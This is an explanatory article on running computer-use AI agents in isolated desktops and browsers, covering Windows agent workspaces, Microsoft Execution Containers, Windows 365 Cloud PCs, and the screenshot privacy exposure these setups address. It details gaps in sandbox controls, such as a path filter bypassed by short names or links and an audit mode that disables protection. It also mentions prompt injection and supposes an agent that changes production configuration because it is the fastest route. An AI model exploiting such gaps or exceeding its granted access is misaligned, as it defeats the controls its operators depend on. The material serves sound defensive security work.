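# Isolated desktops and browsers for AI agents at work: how they contain an agent and what it can still see

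## Why give an AI agent its own screen?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by looking at images of a screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. It uses the same windows and buttons as a person, so it can operate programs without a programming interface, and many offices still rely on such programs. Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)*, a guide to the feature in its agent-building product Copilot Studio, lists data entry, invoice processing and data extraction as typical jobs.

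Some products run the agent on the employee's own desktop, which is the simplest option. Others give it a separate screen, which can be a second Windows session, a virtual machine, a desktop in a data centre or a browser on a provider's servers. This takes more setup, and the main reason for doing it is how the agent perceives the computer.

### The screenshot loop

The AI model usually runs on its provider's servers and has no direct connection to the computer it operates. A program in between passes images one way and actions the other. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the manual for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a cycle that goes like this:

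1. The program sends the model the task in words, together with a list of the actions it may request.
2. The model usually begins by requesting a screenshot. The program captures the screen and returns the image.
3. The model replies with an action, for example a left click 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top, or some text to type.
4. The program performs the action, captures the screen again and returns the new image.
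5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model answers without requesting an action, or until the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft describe much the same loop for their own tools. A model can bundle several actions into one reply, such as clicking a field, typing a number and taking a screenshot. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short scripts that move the mouse and press the keys. Either way, the model keeps receiving pictures of the screen.

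The screenshot action in Anthropic's tool captures the full display, even if the task concerns only part of it. A separate zoom action captures any chosen region at full resolution, so small print is legible too. Anthropic's sample code adds every result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation with each new request, so a screenshot from the third step is sent again at the thirtieth.

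### Forty invoices

Suppose an accounts-payable clerk, who handles a company's bills from suppliers, asks an agent to enter forty PDF invoices in the accounting program. For each one, the agent has to open the PDF, find the supplier, date and amount, type them into a form and submit it. Microsoft's sample instructions for Copilot Studio include a one-invoice version of this job. Meanwhile, the clerk's desktop has a chat window showing a message about payroll, a browser window showing personal email, and a customer file still open from an earlier phone call.

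The task needs only the PDFs and the form, but the screenshots capture everything visible on the screen. If the program takes, for illustration, five screenshots per invoice, the run produces 200 images, and the payroll message appears in every one taken while the chat window is visible. This happens without an attack or a mistake by the agent.

*CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "incidental visual privacy exposure", meaning that private content goes to the model only because it is on the same screen as the task. In the paper's example, a phone user asks an agent to send a beach photo to a friend, and the model also receives the user's recent contacts, message previews and other photos. The clerk's problem is probably worse, because a desktop shows several apps at a time while a phone mostly shows one.

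The obvious remedy is to black out private details in the screenshot before it leaves the machine. Shen and colleagues built a filter for Android phones that works out what the task requires, then shows or masks each element on the screen accordingly. They planted private details in 28 test tasks and scored how much of this someone could still infer from the images of successful runs. The score fell from 0.766 with raw screenshots to 0.268 with the filter. Anonymising only the text barely helped (0.752), since faces, photos and other visual cues remained. However, on a broader set of 116 tasks, the agent completed 64 with the filter and 77 without it.

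Private information is harder to filter out of PC screenshots than Android ones. In *GUIGuard-Bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled the private items in 4,080 screenshots from real agent runs on both platforms. Eight AI models then found an average of 52.9% of the items on Android and 13.5% on PC, where screens are denser and hold more text. Newer models would probably do better, since those tested were from the generation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, well behind today's. The scoring was also strict, counting a find only if both the text and its position matched closely. But a company that wants to keep payroll data out of its screenshots would need a filter that hardly ever misses, and 13.5% is far below that. A separate screen avoids this problem for the clerk's open windows, because no filter has to spot a payroll message that never appears on the agent's screen.

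### View, reach and transmission

The clerk's employer has more to control than the picture, though.

The agent's view is everything shown on the screen it captures. In the clerk's case, that means the invoice and the form, plus the payroll message, the personal email and the customer file.

An agent's reach is usually much larger than its view. Reach is everything the agent could open with its account, files, network access and saved sign-ins, whether or not it has done so. An agent logged in as the clerk can open any folder the clerk can, and any website where the clerk's browser is still signed in.

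Transmission means sending screen images or other data out of the workspace, to a model provider, a log or anyone else. It includes the 200 screenshots, and would include an invoice the agent uploaded to the wrong website.

Products often limit one of these but not the others. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hides other apps on a Mac while the agent controls the screen, which would keep the payroll message out of view. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent still runs on the user's actual desktop. A user who approves Finder, the Mac's file manager, lets the agent read or write any file. The screenshots also still go to the model, though at a reduced size.

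Through one approved browser window, an agent can reach more than it sees, including many of the user's accounts. In OpenAI's Codex app, the agent can see and act only in the apps the user allows. But OpenAI's *Computer Use* warns that in a browser the agent can interact with pages where the user is already signed in, and that websites may treat its clicks as the user's own.

In Copilot Studio, an administrator can restrict an agent to acting on listed websites and programs. The agent can still open other sites, according to Microsoft's guide. In the guide's example, an agent opens Bing from the address bar but cannot click on anything there. The page is still on the screen, so it can appear in the agent's next screenshot.

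A masking filter like the one for phones changes the image that leaves the device, but it doesn't limit which files the agent's account can open. A company also can't stop sending images entirely while the model runs on someone else's servers, because the agent can't continue without an image of some kind.

### Where the agent can run

The possible places, from least to most separate from the employee's PC, run roughly as follows.

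1. The employee's own session. The agent shares the desktop, the programs and the sign-ins. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for its desktop assistant, states that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications" and advises users to close sensitive files first. As of November 2026 Anthropic did not offer this feature on its Team and Enterprise plans.

2. A restricted process. The agent's code stays in the employee's environment, but Windows blocks files and network domains outside a set policy. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommends this for coding agents, and suggests a separate session for work that needs its own desktop. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a software layer that enforces declared limits on agents, covers both.

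3. A separate session on the same PC. The agent has its own account, desktop, clipboard and input, as in Microsoft's experimental agent workspace. It shares the hardware and the installed copy of Windows with the employee, along with any folders that the two accounts can both open.

4. A local virtual machine. This is a software-simulated computer with its own operating system, which a program called a hypervisor keeps apart from the rest of the PC. It shares the physical machine, usually the network connection, and whatever folders someone chooses to connect.

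5. A cloud desktop. The agent works on a complete Windows machine in a data centre, such as those that Microsoft supplies through Windows 365 for Agents. It shares no hardware with the employee's PC, but it can share the company's accounts and internal systems.

6. A hosted browser. The browser runs on a provider's servers and starts with none of the employee's files or windows. The version in Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs* sits outside the customer's own device management, and Microsoft does not recommend it for production use.

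This order ranks the options by distance from the PC, which is a poor guide to how much an agent can access. According to Microsoft's slide deck *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio*, one of the company's two cloud options, the hosted browser, cannot access internal resources, while the other, a pool of cloud desktops, has single sign-on to them. An agent in a distant data centre may therefore be able to open more of a company's records than a tightly restricted process on the clerk's own laptop.

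For the forty invoices, any placement from the separate session onwards keeps the clerk's three stray windows off the agent's screen. But someone must then give the agent a folder or mailbox to read the invoices from and a way to sign in to the accounting program. If the clerk shares the whole Documents folder and the customer file is in it, the agent can reach that file again and will see its contents on opening it. If the accounting program runs only on the company's internal network, Microsoft's hosted browser cannot do the job. Isolation repeatedly raises this problem because the work requires some of the access that the separation took away, and the company has to decide how much to restore.

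The options on the list differ little in what they transmit. The images go to the model provider whether the environment runs on a laptop or in a data centre, and renting the environment can involve another company. OpenAI reminds developers who use an outside browser or desktop service that the service has its own data policy.

### From protecting the PC to protecting the data

Companies have long given staff virtual desktops, which run on a central server and appear on whatever device the employee is using. ND-ISAC's *The Role of VDI for CMMC* (2025), a white paper on security rules for US defence contractors, explains that they are attractive because sensitive data stays on the server and the employee's device becomes "merely a conduit for encrypted keyboard, video, and mouse traffic". Microsoft began selling its own version, the Cloud PC, in 2021. Its service for agents runs on identical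 infrastructure, according to Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026), which argues that agents need their own secure environments and should not burden people by sharing theirs. Sharing is also impractical because a person and an agent cannot comfortably use the same mouse.

Hosted browsers grew out of remote browser isolation. CISA (2023), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, describes it as a barrier that treats all web traffic as untrustworthy. Web pages run in a container in the cloud, the service strips out malicious code, and the employee receives the cleaned result. NSA's *Steps to Secure Web Browsing* lists drawbacks, including higher cost and a single point of failure.

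The older design, remote browser isolation, protected the employee's PC from dangerous web pages while the employee viewed them from outside the barrier. An AI agent works inside the barrier, which now has to keep the employee's messages, files and sign-ins away from it. Images of the screen go to a model instead of the employee's monitor. Web pages are still untrustworthy. A page may contain text that the agent mistakes for instructions, a problem known as prompt injection, and the agent reading it may have a working sign-in to the accounting program.

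## How does Windows separate an agent from the employee on the same PC?

Windows can keep several people signed in on one PC at once, each in a separate session. If a colleague signs in to a clerk's PC under another name, the clerk's programs keep running out of sight while the colleague sees a different desktop. Microsoft's agent workspace similarly gives an AI agent its own session, but the clerk can keep using the PC while the agent works.

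### The agent workspace

Microsoft's October 2025 support page, *Experimental Agentic Features*, introduced the workspace as a preview for Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows. The first product to use it was Copilot Actions, a Copilot app feature that clicks, types and scrolls in other programs. It can, for example, crop a set of images or rename a batch of files, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft is adding an 'experimental agentic features' toggle to Windows 11*. The user can watch Copilot work, or minimise it and do something else.

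The "Experimental agentic features" switch in the Settings app lets Windows create agent accounts and workspaces, which apps such as Copilot then use. The switch is off by default and adds no AI to the PC itself. Only an administrator of the device can turn it on, so the clerk probably can't do so on a company PC. If the IT department turns it on, it applies to everyone who uses the device.

Each agent has its own account and permissions, so giving one agent access to a folder does not give other agents access. According to Microsoft's design principles, an agent must never hold more rights than the person who started it, including administrator rights. But the agent accounts that Insiders tried in late 2025 had looser rules than Microsoft was planning for later releases. Separate accounts also help an investigator tell whether the employee or the agent deleted a file.

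The separate session keeps the clerk's three stray windows out of the agent's screenshots. However, Microsoft describes the workspace only as "limiting the visibility" that the agent has into the user's desktop activity, and does not promise that the agent sees none of it.

A virtual machine would separate the agent from the employee more thoroughly, but Microsoft chose a session because it is lighter. A session's memory and processor use rise and fall with the agent's activity, and common operations run more efficiently than in a full virtual machine such as Windows Sandbox, the disposable one that comes with Windows.

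### What the agent can open

The access rules for the workspace are quite specific:

- **The employee's files.** The agent can get read and write access to six folders in the employee's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Pictures, Videos and Music. This holds even if the employee has redirected those folders to another location.
- **Programs.** The agent can use any app that an administrator has installed for all users of the PC. To keep an app away from the agent, the administrator has to install it for particular users instead. It is also possible to install an app only for the agent.
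- **Common folders.** The agent can open any folder that all authenticated users can open, meaning every account that signs in to the PC. Microsoft's example is the public user profile.

The six folders hold most of what an office worker saves by hand. If the clerk downloaded the customer file from an email, it is in Downloads, where an agent with access to the six folders can read, change or delete it.

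The grant leaves out the rest of the profile, most importantly AppData, a hidden folder where browsers and many other programs keep their settings and saved sign-ins. An agent that opens a browser in the workspace therefore starts without the clerk's email and banking sign-ins.

When someone creates a folder directly on the C: drive, such as C:\Scans, Windows usually lets every signed-in account read and change its contents. The agent's account can therefore open the folder even if nobody has shared it with the agent. Many offices have a few folders like this, often because an old scanner or accounting program needed somewhere to put its files.

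These rules cover files and programs. They put no limit on transmission, either to websites or to the model provider.

### Asking first

In the earliest version, an app such as Copilot could get access to the six folders just by requesting it. The user could limit this only by turning the whole feature off. Since a December 2025 update, Windows asks the user by default when an agent requests files from these folders, and each agent has a settings page with three options: "Allow always", "Ask every time" and "Never allow".

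Microsoft describes the choice as covering all six folders together. A clerk who lets the agent into Documents to fetch the invoices also lets it into Desktop and Downloads. The clerk might avoid this by copying the forty PDFs into the public profile, which the agent can open anyway, and setting the six folders to "Never allow", but everyone else with an account on the PC could then read the invoices too.

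The same update brought agent connectors into the workspace. A connector is a small program that lets an agent fetch data from an app or use its functions without looking at the screen, so the agent can get information that never appears in a screenshot. Windows runs connectors inside the workspace by default and asks the user's permission before an agent uses them.

Microsoft listed three faults in the preview:

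- The PC would not go to sleep while Copilot had an active conversation.
- Anyone trying to shut down or restart could get a warning that "Someone else is still using this PC".
- On some company PCs, Windows left behind profiles it had created for agent accounts after the conversation ended. These were PCs that used Endpoint Privilege Management, a Microsoft tool for controlling administrator rights. Microsoft was working on a fix.

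None of these looks like a security hole. The shutdown warning is accurate in a way, since Windows treats the agent as another signed-in user who may have unsaved work. The leftover profiles are more of a problem for a company that wants no trace of a job to remain after it ends.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft previewed its broader system, MXC, in June 2026 and made it generally available on 7 October. MXC is a toolkit for any developer, whereas agent workspace offers one kind of separation, chiefly to Copilot. A developer using MXC writes a policy listing the files, network access and interface functions a program may use, and MXC enforces it with one of several isolation methods.

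*MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026), a source-code study that the company Origin published two days after the preview, lists ten such methods across Windows, Linux and Mac. One is an empty placeholder, and the others range from a restricted process to a disposable virtual machine. The two that matter most for an agent on an employee's PC differ as follows.

| | Process isolation | Session isolation |
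|---|---|---|
| Where the program runs | In the employee's session | In its own session |
| Identity | A restricted identity for the container | A separate agent account |
| Files | Those the policy lists, plus some that Windows opens to all sandboxed apps | Folders shared with it, plus whatever the agent account can open anyway |
| Clipboard and input | The employee's, with access blocked by default | Its own |
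| Suited to | Coding agents and short pieces of generated code | Long-running work, or work that needs a desktop |
| Label in June 2026 | Mostly stable | Experimental, on test builds of Windows only |

Process isolation builds on AppContainer, a sandbox that Windows already had for apps. In the version that Holmwood studied, a run works roughly like this:

1. MXC registers an identity for the container. Windows gives it a security identifier, the number it uses to recognise an account or program in permission lists.
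2. MXC adds the few capabilities that the policy allows, such as internet access. Without them the program can do almost nothing.
3. MXC opens the listed files and folders to that identity. On suitable versions of Windows, it hands the whole policy to the operating system. Otherwise it edits the permissions on the real files, and keeps a record so that it can undo the edits even after a crash.
4. It creates the program in a paused state. The program gets a fresh set of environment variables, the settings that programs normally inherit from whatever started them. Developers often keep passwords there.
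5. It attaches the limits on the interface, then lets the program run. The limits apply from the first instruction.

A policy can separately block a program from reading the clipboard, writing to it, sending fake keystrokes and clicks to other windows, switching desktops and changing display settings. It can also block its access to the part of Windows that handles graphics and windows. MXC comes with a test program that tries these operations from inside a container and checks that they fail.

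GitHub's Copilot command-line tool adopted process isolation for the code it generates, according to Microsoft. The method doesn't suit the clerk's agent, whose whole job is to send clicks and keystrokes to other programs. If a developer relaxed the isolation enough for the agent to fill in the accounting form, it would be back on the clerk's desktop, where it could see the payroll message.

The separation also depends on how much of the agent the developer puts in the container. According to *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of the October release, developers can contain only the generated code, a single tool or the entire agent. Microsoft's developer guide, *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session and sends only its tool calls and code to a container. In one of the guide's demonstrations, Sai, an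 agent from the company Simular, uses MXC to confine its shell commands to one folder, which protects the other files from a bad command. But if another part of an agent takes screenshots from outside the container, the limits on its commands don't restrict what the screenshots capture. A company whose supplier advertises MXC should therefore ask which parts of the agent it contains.

### The life of an isolation session

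Session isolation is closer to the agent workspace. MXC asks Windows for a new user account and runs the program as that user. Holmwood traces the steps in the code:

1. **Register.** The program that wants a session registers itself with Windows.
2. **Create the user.** Windows creates an agent account and chooses its name.
3. **Share folders.** MXC asks Windows to give the account access to the folders that the calling program requested. A filter first removes certain dangerous requests.
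4. **Start the session.**
5. **Run the program.** MXC passes text between the program and its caller until the program exits.
6. **Stop and remove.** MXC stops the session and removes the agent account. It leaves the registration in place, because other sessions from the same caller may be using it.

A caller can also keep the session open between steps and run several programs in it. For the forty invoices, the caller could create one account, share one folder and process the whole batch before cleaning up. In June, session isolation was the only method in MXC that worked this way, while the others set everything up and took it down for each command.

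The folder has to be shared explicitly because Windows checks each program that tries to open a file against the file's list of permitted accounts and groups. It uses the program's token, which identifies the program's account and the groups that account belongs to. The clerk's profile is normally open to the clerk, the administrators and Windows itself. The agent account has a different security identifier, which matches none of those entries, so Windows denies it access.

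This difference also keeps the agent from the clerk's personal settings in the Windows registry and from the clerk's sign-in token. Programs also protect some of the clerk's secrets, such as saved passwords, with a Windows service that encrypts data using keys tied to a particular user. Even if the agent obtained a copy of an encrypted file, it couldn't decrypt it because it runs as a different user.

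In June, Holmwood could not tell whether the agent account would have the same access as an ordinary local user or something more restricted. MXC's code never sets the account's privileges and leaves that to a Windows component that Microsoft had not yet released. If the agent had an ordinary user's access, it could open C:\Scans here as well.

### The filter on shared folders

The filter in step 3 exists because sharing a folder also shares everything inside it. Without the filter, a developer who requests C:\ would give the agent the entire drive. A comment in the code calls this "catastrophic" and describes the filter as an emergency measure until Microsoft fixes the underlying Windows function.

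The filter compares each requested path with a fixed list and silently drops any match. The list contains the roots of all 26 drive letters, the Windows folder, the folder that holds all user profiles, the program folders and the shared program data. But the filter compares only the text of the path. Holmwood quotes a comment listing what gets past it, including alternative spellings, such as the old short form PROGRA~1 for Program Files, and links from a harmless-looking folder to a protected one.

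Those gaps seem fairly minor, since a developer would have to exploit them deliberately. An ordinary mistake could matter more, because the list blocks the folder that holds all the profiles but not the clerk's own profile inside it. To save time, a developer could request C:\Users\ followed by the clerk's name, and the filter would allow it. The agent would then get all six familiar folders and AppData. The encrypted passwords would probably stay unreadable, but plenty of other data there is not encrypted.

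### Which of the June warnings still hold?

Microsoft warned in the preview's public code repository that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". A profile is a set of limits that MXC applies. The warning covered process isolation too, although the repository called that method stable. "Stable" seems to have meant only that developers could use the method without switching on experimental features, not that it would stop an attacker.

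Microsoft also knew of cases where the policies that MXC generated were "overly permissive". On Windows, a policy could list the files a program was allowed to use, but could not yet make exceptions within that list. It also could not yet filter by website, although Holmwood had already found code for this that would tie a firewall rule to a single container.

By October Microsoft was making a much stronger claim, describing its containers as one would describe a security boundary. In the example from *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a coding agent updating a website may read the production server's configuration but not change it. The agent might conclude that changing the configuration is the fastest way to finish, but the container should block the change whatever the model or its code tries to do. The agent also has no control over the policy, so it cannot rewrite the rules.

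Even so, general availability does not settle whether the boundary holds. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) points out that it is not a security certification, and that Microsoft's claims about enforcement are its own. The June warnings now stand roughly as follows:

- **No security boundary.** It remains unclear whether Microsoft has formally withdrawn this warning. A company that plans to rely on MXC should check the current notes in the repository and get a direct answer from Microsoft.
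- **Overly permissive policies.** Microsoft promised to fix the known cases before making MXC more widely available, so it has presumably done so. The June warning did not list them, which makes this hard for an outsider to check.
- **The stopgap filter.** Its present status is also unclear, but the code is public. The comment instructs developers to delete the filter once Windows has a proper fix, so a developer can look for the file. If it is still there, the fix has probably not arrived.

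Version 1.0 includes an audit mode for diagnosing problems, which turns off the sandbox's protection, according to CodeReport Global. If a developer used it to find out why an agent kept failing and then forgot to turn it off, the agent would work well but without the sandbox's limits. CodeReport Global recommends testing the file and network limits on the actual machines, because the isolation methods do not all enforce a policy in the same way.

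Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported in October that policies for managing MXC through Intune, Microsoft's tool for administering company devices, would come "soon" and would cover process containers. Until then, the limits on an agent depend largely on what its developer wrote.

### Can an agent use a screen there?

Microsoft said in its June announcement that the first release of session isolation would support only non-interactive sessions, with more to follow. A non-interactive session runs programs in the background with no desktop to view or click on, so a computer-use agent that works from screenshots would have nothing to capture.

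The code that Holmwood read is consistent with this. When MXC starts a program in the session, it sets the program's text input and output, working folder, time limit and environment variables. That is enough for a script that reads forty PDFs and writes the suppliers, dates and amounts to a spreadsheet, but not for typing them into the accounting program's form. This is a little odd, given that the same announcement recommends session isolation for work that needs its own desktop.

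There was no clear sign by November 2026 that this had changed. Microsoft's developer guide presented "process isolation and session containment" side by side but did not mention interactive desktops. Its demonstrations mostly involved files and commands, such as building an app from local files or turning data into a web page.

It is also unclear whether session isolation is still experimental. In June it required both a test build of Windows and a special setting. CodeReport Global's account of the October release lists it between process containers and the experimental micro-VMs, in a sentence that doesn't make clear whether session isolation is experimental too. Process containers require Windows 11 version 24H2 or later. Developers who want to use sessions should check the current requirements before building on the feature.

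The original agent workspace did have a desktop for the agent. Microsoft's *The secure, open platform for AI and agents*, an earlier version of the developer guide, still listed the workspace as a private preview in May 2026. In July, the tutorial *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11* still described the same switch, which was off by default. By November, the developer guide no longer mentioned the workspace. Microsoft seems to have moved its effort to MXC, although the switch may well remain on some PCs.

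Of the two local designs, the workspace gave the agent a screen but was only ever a preview, while MXC is a released product whose sessions, as far as Microsoft has made clear, have no screen. An employer who wants an agent to click through the accounting program this year would do better to look at the cloud desktops of Windows 365 for Agents, which has been generally available since at least June.

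## How does an agent work on a Cloud PC?

In Windows 365 for Agents, as Microsoft describes it, several agents share a company's pool of Cloud PCs. An agent borrows one for a job and returns it afterwards, and the service resets it for the next agent. An employee, by contrast, uses a Cloud PC much like an office computer, with the same machine every day and their files still on it.

### Setting up the pool

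An administrator creates the pool by filling in a provisioning policy in Intune. According to Microsoft's instructions, the administrator chooses a billing plan, a region, which agents may use the pool, and how many machines to keep available, from 1 to 200. The administrator also picks an image, the template for each machine's disk. Microsoft supplies standard images, and a company can upload its own with the accounting program already installed. Windows 365 then creates the machines in about 20 to 30 minutes.

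Every machine in the pool is a copy of the image, so every agent assigned to that pool can reach anything in the image. If an administrator builds the image from an old accounts-department PC, a forgotten customer file could be copied onto every machine. Deleting the file from the image later may not remove it from existing machines, because Windows 365 doesn't automatically rebuild them when the policy changes.

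### One job from start to finish

The application that runs the agent borrows the Cloud PC on its behalf. Microsoft's *W365 for Agents API overview*, a guide for developers, describes a sequence that would go like this for the forty invoices:

1. **Check-out.** The application requests a Cloud PC from the pool, which can take up to 30 seconds. It receives a session number and two web addresses, one for operating the machine and one for watching it. If the connection drops, the application can repeat the request without reserving a second machine.
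2. **Connection.** The agent connects through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to tools, and gets a list of the tools available on this machine.
3. **Work.** The agent runs the usual screenshot loop over this connection, with the Cloud PC's desktop as the screen.
4. **Supervision, if needed.** A person can watch live video of the desktop inside the application and take over the mouse and keyboard, for example to sign in.
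5. **Check-in.** When the last invoice is in, the application releases the machine. If it forgets to, the service reclaims the machine after 30 minutes without activity.

Besides using the mouse and keyboard, the tools in step 3 can run commands, control a browser directly, and read the labels and buttons that Windows exposes to accessibility software. An agent could therefore read a folder of PDFs with a command, without displaying them, and a company that checks only the screenshots could miss this. In documentation from the preview period, Microsoft mentions a list of permitted commands and protection for system processes, which should rule out some of the worst uses.

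At check-out, the developer also chooses which identity the session uses, which largely determines what the agent can reach. The default is a person's identity, but the developer can instead use the agent's own or run the session under the machine's system account with no user.

The takeover feature always gives control to the latest person to request it, so two supervisors could take the mouse from each other in the middle of an invoice. A developer can avoid this by making some viewers watch-only.

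### What the reset removes

Microsoft says the agents' Cloud PCs are stateless, with "no state carried forward" between sessions. The next session starts from the provisioned state, which is the image plus the company's settings. Microsoft doesn't list what is deleted, but this reset should remove the downloaded PDFs, the browser's history and cookies, and any sign-ins left on the machine. If a machine fails a health check during a job, the service quarantines and replaces it.

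This reset is more thorough than the clean-up in the agent workspace preview, where Windows sometimes left an agent's profile behind on a company PC. However, the service acknowledges a check-in immediately and finishes the reset later in the background, so the acknowledgement doesn't prove that the invoices are gone.

Resetting the Cloud PC doesn't undo changes the agent made elsewhere. The forty entries stay in the accounting program, as intended, and any files the agent saved to a shared folder stay there. If the agent typed an amount wrongly, the reset won't correct it.

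Microsoft's management tools also keep records. Agent 365, the company's system for governing agents, stores the clerk's request and the agent's activity. Entra, its identity service, logs sign-ins by the clerk and the agent. Defender, its security tool, adds threat alerts, and Purview, its data-governance tool, records which data the agent used. An investigator could use these records to trace a wrong payment back to the request that led to it.

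The screenshots have already gone to the model provider by then, and wiping the Cloud PC does not delete the provider's copies. The service can also produce time-stamped screenshots for auditing.

### What it separates and what it connects

The clerk's laptop and the agent's Cloud PC don't share a desktop, disk or clipboard. The Cloud PC is a virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure subscription, and it accepts no incoming connections from the internet. According to Microsoft, the user's device and the Cloud PC both connect outwards to its cloud, which links them. A stranger scanning the internet therefore can't connect directly to the agent's desktop. Blocking incoming connections doesn't restrict which sites the agent's browser can visit, because that traffic is outgoing.

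The Cloud PC belongs to the company's Entra directory and appears in Intune beside employees' computers. Administrators can install company programs on it, apply security policies, and block it from company resources if it doesn't comply with them. In June 2026 Microsoft was still developing recommended security settings for agents' machines, so early customers had to work out more of the settings themselves.

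Microsoft argued that same month that if an attacker compromises the agent, the impact stays within "a disposable cloud instance". That is a fair description of the damage to the computer, but how far the damage spreads depends mainly on what the agent's account can do. For example, an agent that can sign in to the accounting program can change a supplier's bank details, and resetting the Cloud PC doesn't change them back.

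### The products that use it

Microsoft announced a public preview of the service on 18 November 2025. At first, companies mostly got these machines through other products, which handled the setup. The service became generally available in the week of 1 June 2026, according to Microsoft (2026), and companies can now define their own pools in Intune for agents they manage through Agent 365.

Copilot Studio is the product closest to the clerk's needs. A company that has built an agent there can give it a pool of Cloud PCs where it can operate websites and programs. Project Opal, part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, lets employees hand over a work task without building an agent first, and completes it on a managed Cloud PC. Microsoft handles the setup for both in the products' own portals, but the machines still appear in Intune.

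Researcher, also part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, gathers material and writes reports. Its computer-use version, Researcher with Computer Use, can click through a website over several steps while the user watches. This version runs on Linux, and *Windows 365 for Agents unlocks secured, scalable AI automation* (Elaine You, 2025) called it the first Microsoft product to use Linux Cloud PCs, which implies that Copilot Studio and Opal were using Windows. Linux with a browser is enough for reading websites, but it wouldn't run the clerk's accounting program if that exists only for Windows.

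For companies that manage their own agents through Agent 365, Microsoft started with Windows machines and listed Linux as "coming soon". On its current product page, Microsoft describes the service as supporting both.

A Cloud PC doesn't have to be linked to a company's directory. Manus, which makes general-purpose AI agents, was using Cloud PCs outside any company domain to help consumers create PowerPoint presentations. An agent on such a machine has no company sign-in to misuse, but it also has no company records to work with.

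### Reaching servers in the company's own building

Many companies keep their oldest programs and file shares on their own servers. Until recently, Microsoft had no documented way for an agent with a cloud-only account to reach them from a Cloud PC. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview of this kind of access on 17 November.

The agent needs a network route to the server and permission to use what is on it. Thomas Marcussen (2026), in *Windows 365 for Agents: On-Premises App Access*, an independent guide for administrators, uses a shared folder of contracts as the example:

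1. A program on the Cloud PC, the Global Secure Access client, picks out traffic for the company's private servers and sends it to Microsoft's network.
2. A connector on one of the company's own servers passes the traffic on to the file server.
3. The agent signs in with a cloud account that has no password and no counterpart in the company's local directory. Microsoft's cloud then issues a ticket, an encrypted pass for that particular server, which lists the company groups that the agent belongs to.
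4. The file server decrypts the ticket with its own key and compares the groups with its existing permissions, as it would for an employee.

The company doesn't have to change the file server, because the server already gives access to a certain group, and that group now includes a member that exists only in the cloud.

An IT department can easily give an agent too much access this way. If it adds the invoice agent to the existing accounts-payable group, the agent can open everything the group can open on any server along the route, which might include years of contracts and supplier bank details. A new group with access only to the invoice folder would prevent most of this, as would a connector that leads only to the servers the job requires.

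Some companies store records on their own servers to keep them out of the cloud. Once an agent opens one of those records on its screen, a picture of it goes to the Cloud PC's application and then to the model provider, even if the file itself never leaves the company's servers.

### Machines that keep their data

The same November announcement included persistent Cloud PCs, which Microsoft is testing privately with members of Frontier, its early-access programme. They are meant for agents that automate a business process over a long period. For example, an agent that chases suppliers for missing invoices may wait days for a reply, and it would be wasteful to set up the machine again each morning and have the agent work out where it had stopped.

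The drawback is that data can build up. If the invoice agent handles forty PDFs a day and never deletes them, it will have 10,000 on the disk after 250 working days. A browser sign-in that a supervisor entered in March might still work in June. A file containing malicious instructions could also stay in the Downloads folder, where the agent could open it again, whereas the next reset would delete it from an ordinary pooled machine.

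Microsoft hasn't published detailed rules on what these machines keep or for how long. A company in the private preview would want its own schedule for deleting files and signing out. It should also avoid using the same machine for unrelated jobs, since an invoice agent could then reach whatever a payroll agent left behind.

For agents built on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI application developers, a preview of simpler setup should begin later, in early 2027. The change makes Cloud PCs available to more agents, but it doesn't by itself give any agent more access.

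### Does MXC run inside these machines?

MXC apparently isn't integrated into Windows 365 for Agents yet. In June, Microsoft described the integration as a "future addition", and the November list of improvements to the service doesn't include it.

The Cloud PC keeps the agent away from the clerk's computer, while MXC could keep one part of the agent away from other things on the Cloud PC. For example, MXC could stop a script the agent has just written from reading the rest of the invoice folder. Until the integration arrives, an agent on a Cloud PC may not have both layers of protection.

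### What it costs

In the US, Microsoft charges $0.40 an hour for a machine that it provides on demand, and adds $5 a month to keep a machine always available. Licensing School's *GA of Windows 365 for Agents* reported the same prices at the June launch. Prices are higher in other regions. The table shows the monthly bill for an agent that works three hours on each of 21 working days, or 63 hours.

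| Region | Price per hour | 63 hours on demand | 63 hours, always available |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $0.40 | $25.20 | $30.20 |
| Europe and UK | $0.52 | $32.76 | $39.26 |
| Asia and India | $0.56 | $35.28 | $42.28 |
| South America | $0.80 | $50.40 | $60.40 |

France and Switzerland have a separate rate of $0.572 an hour, slightly above the rest of Europe.

How a company divides up the work could affect the price more than the region does. According to preview documentation from April 2026, Microsoft rounded each task up to the next full hour, and a task was the series of operations that fulfils one instruction. The current price list lists only hourly usage, so it is unclear whether the rule still applies. If each invoice takes three minutes, one instruction to process all 40 would use two hours under that rule and cost $0.80. Forty separate instructions would count as forty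 hours and cost $16. Over 21 days, that would be $336 instead of $16.80. A company should check how it is billed for a small batch before it starts sending invoices one by one.

A free trial gives each organisation 50 hours of use by published agents, which is enough to measure how long an agent takes to process forty invoices. Runs from Copilot Studio's built-in test chat aren't billed.

Besides paying for the machine, a company that manages its own pool needs Intune and Agent 365 licences and pays separately for the AI model. To give agents access to servers on its own premises, it needs another licence, for either Entra Private Access or the larger Entra Suite. Since November, new customers have paid through Copilot Credits, a shared billing unit for Microsoft's usage-based AI services. Marcussen warns that if no spending policy covers the agent, the agent can't check out a machine and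 looks broken. An existing pool that switches to credits can't switch back.

Amazon WorkSpaces and Citrix also provide cloud desktops. The hourly price is a poor way to compare them with Microsoft's service. A buyer should check whether the alternative gives each agent its own account, resets the machine after every job and lets a supervisor take over. A company that has to build those features itself could easily spend more than it saves on the hourly price.

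### Results so far

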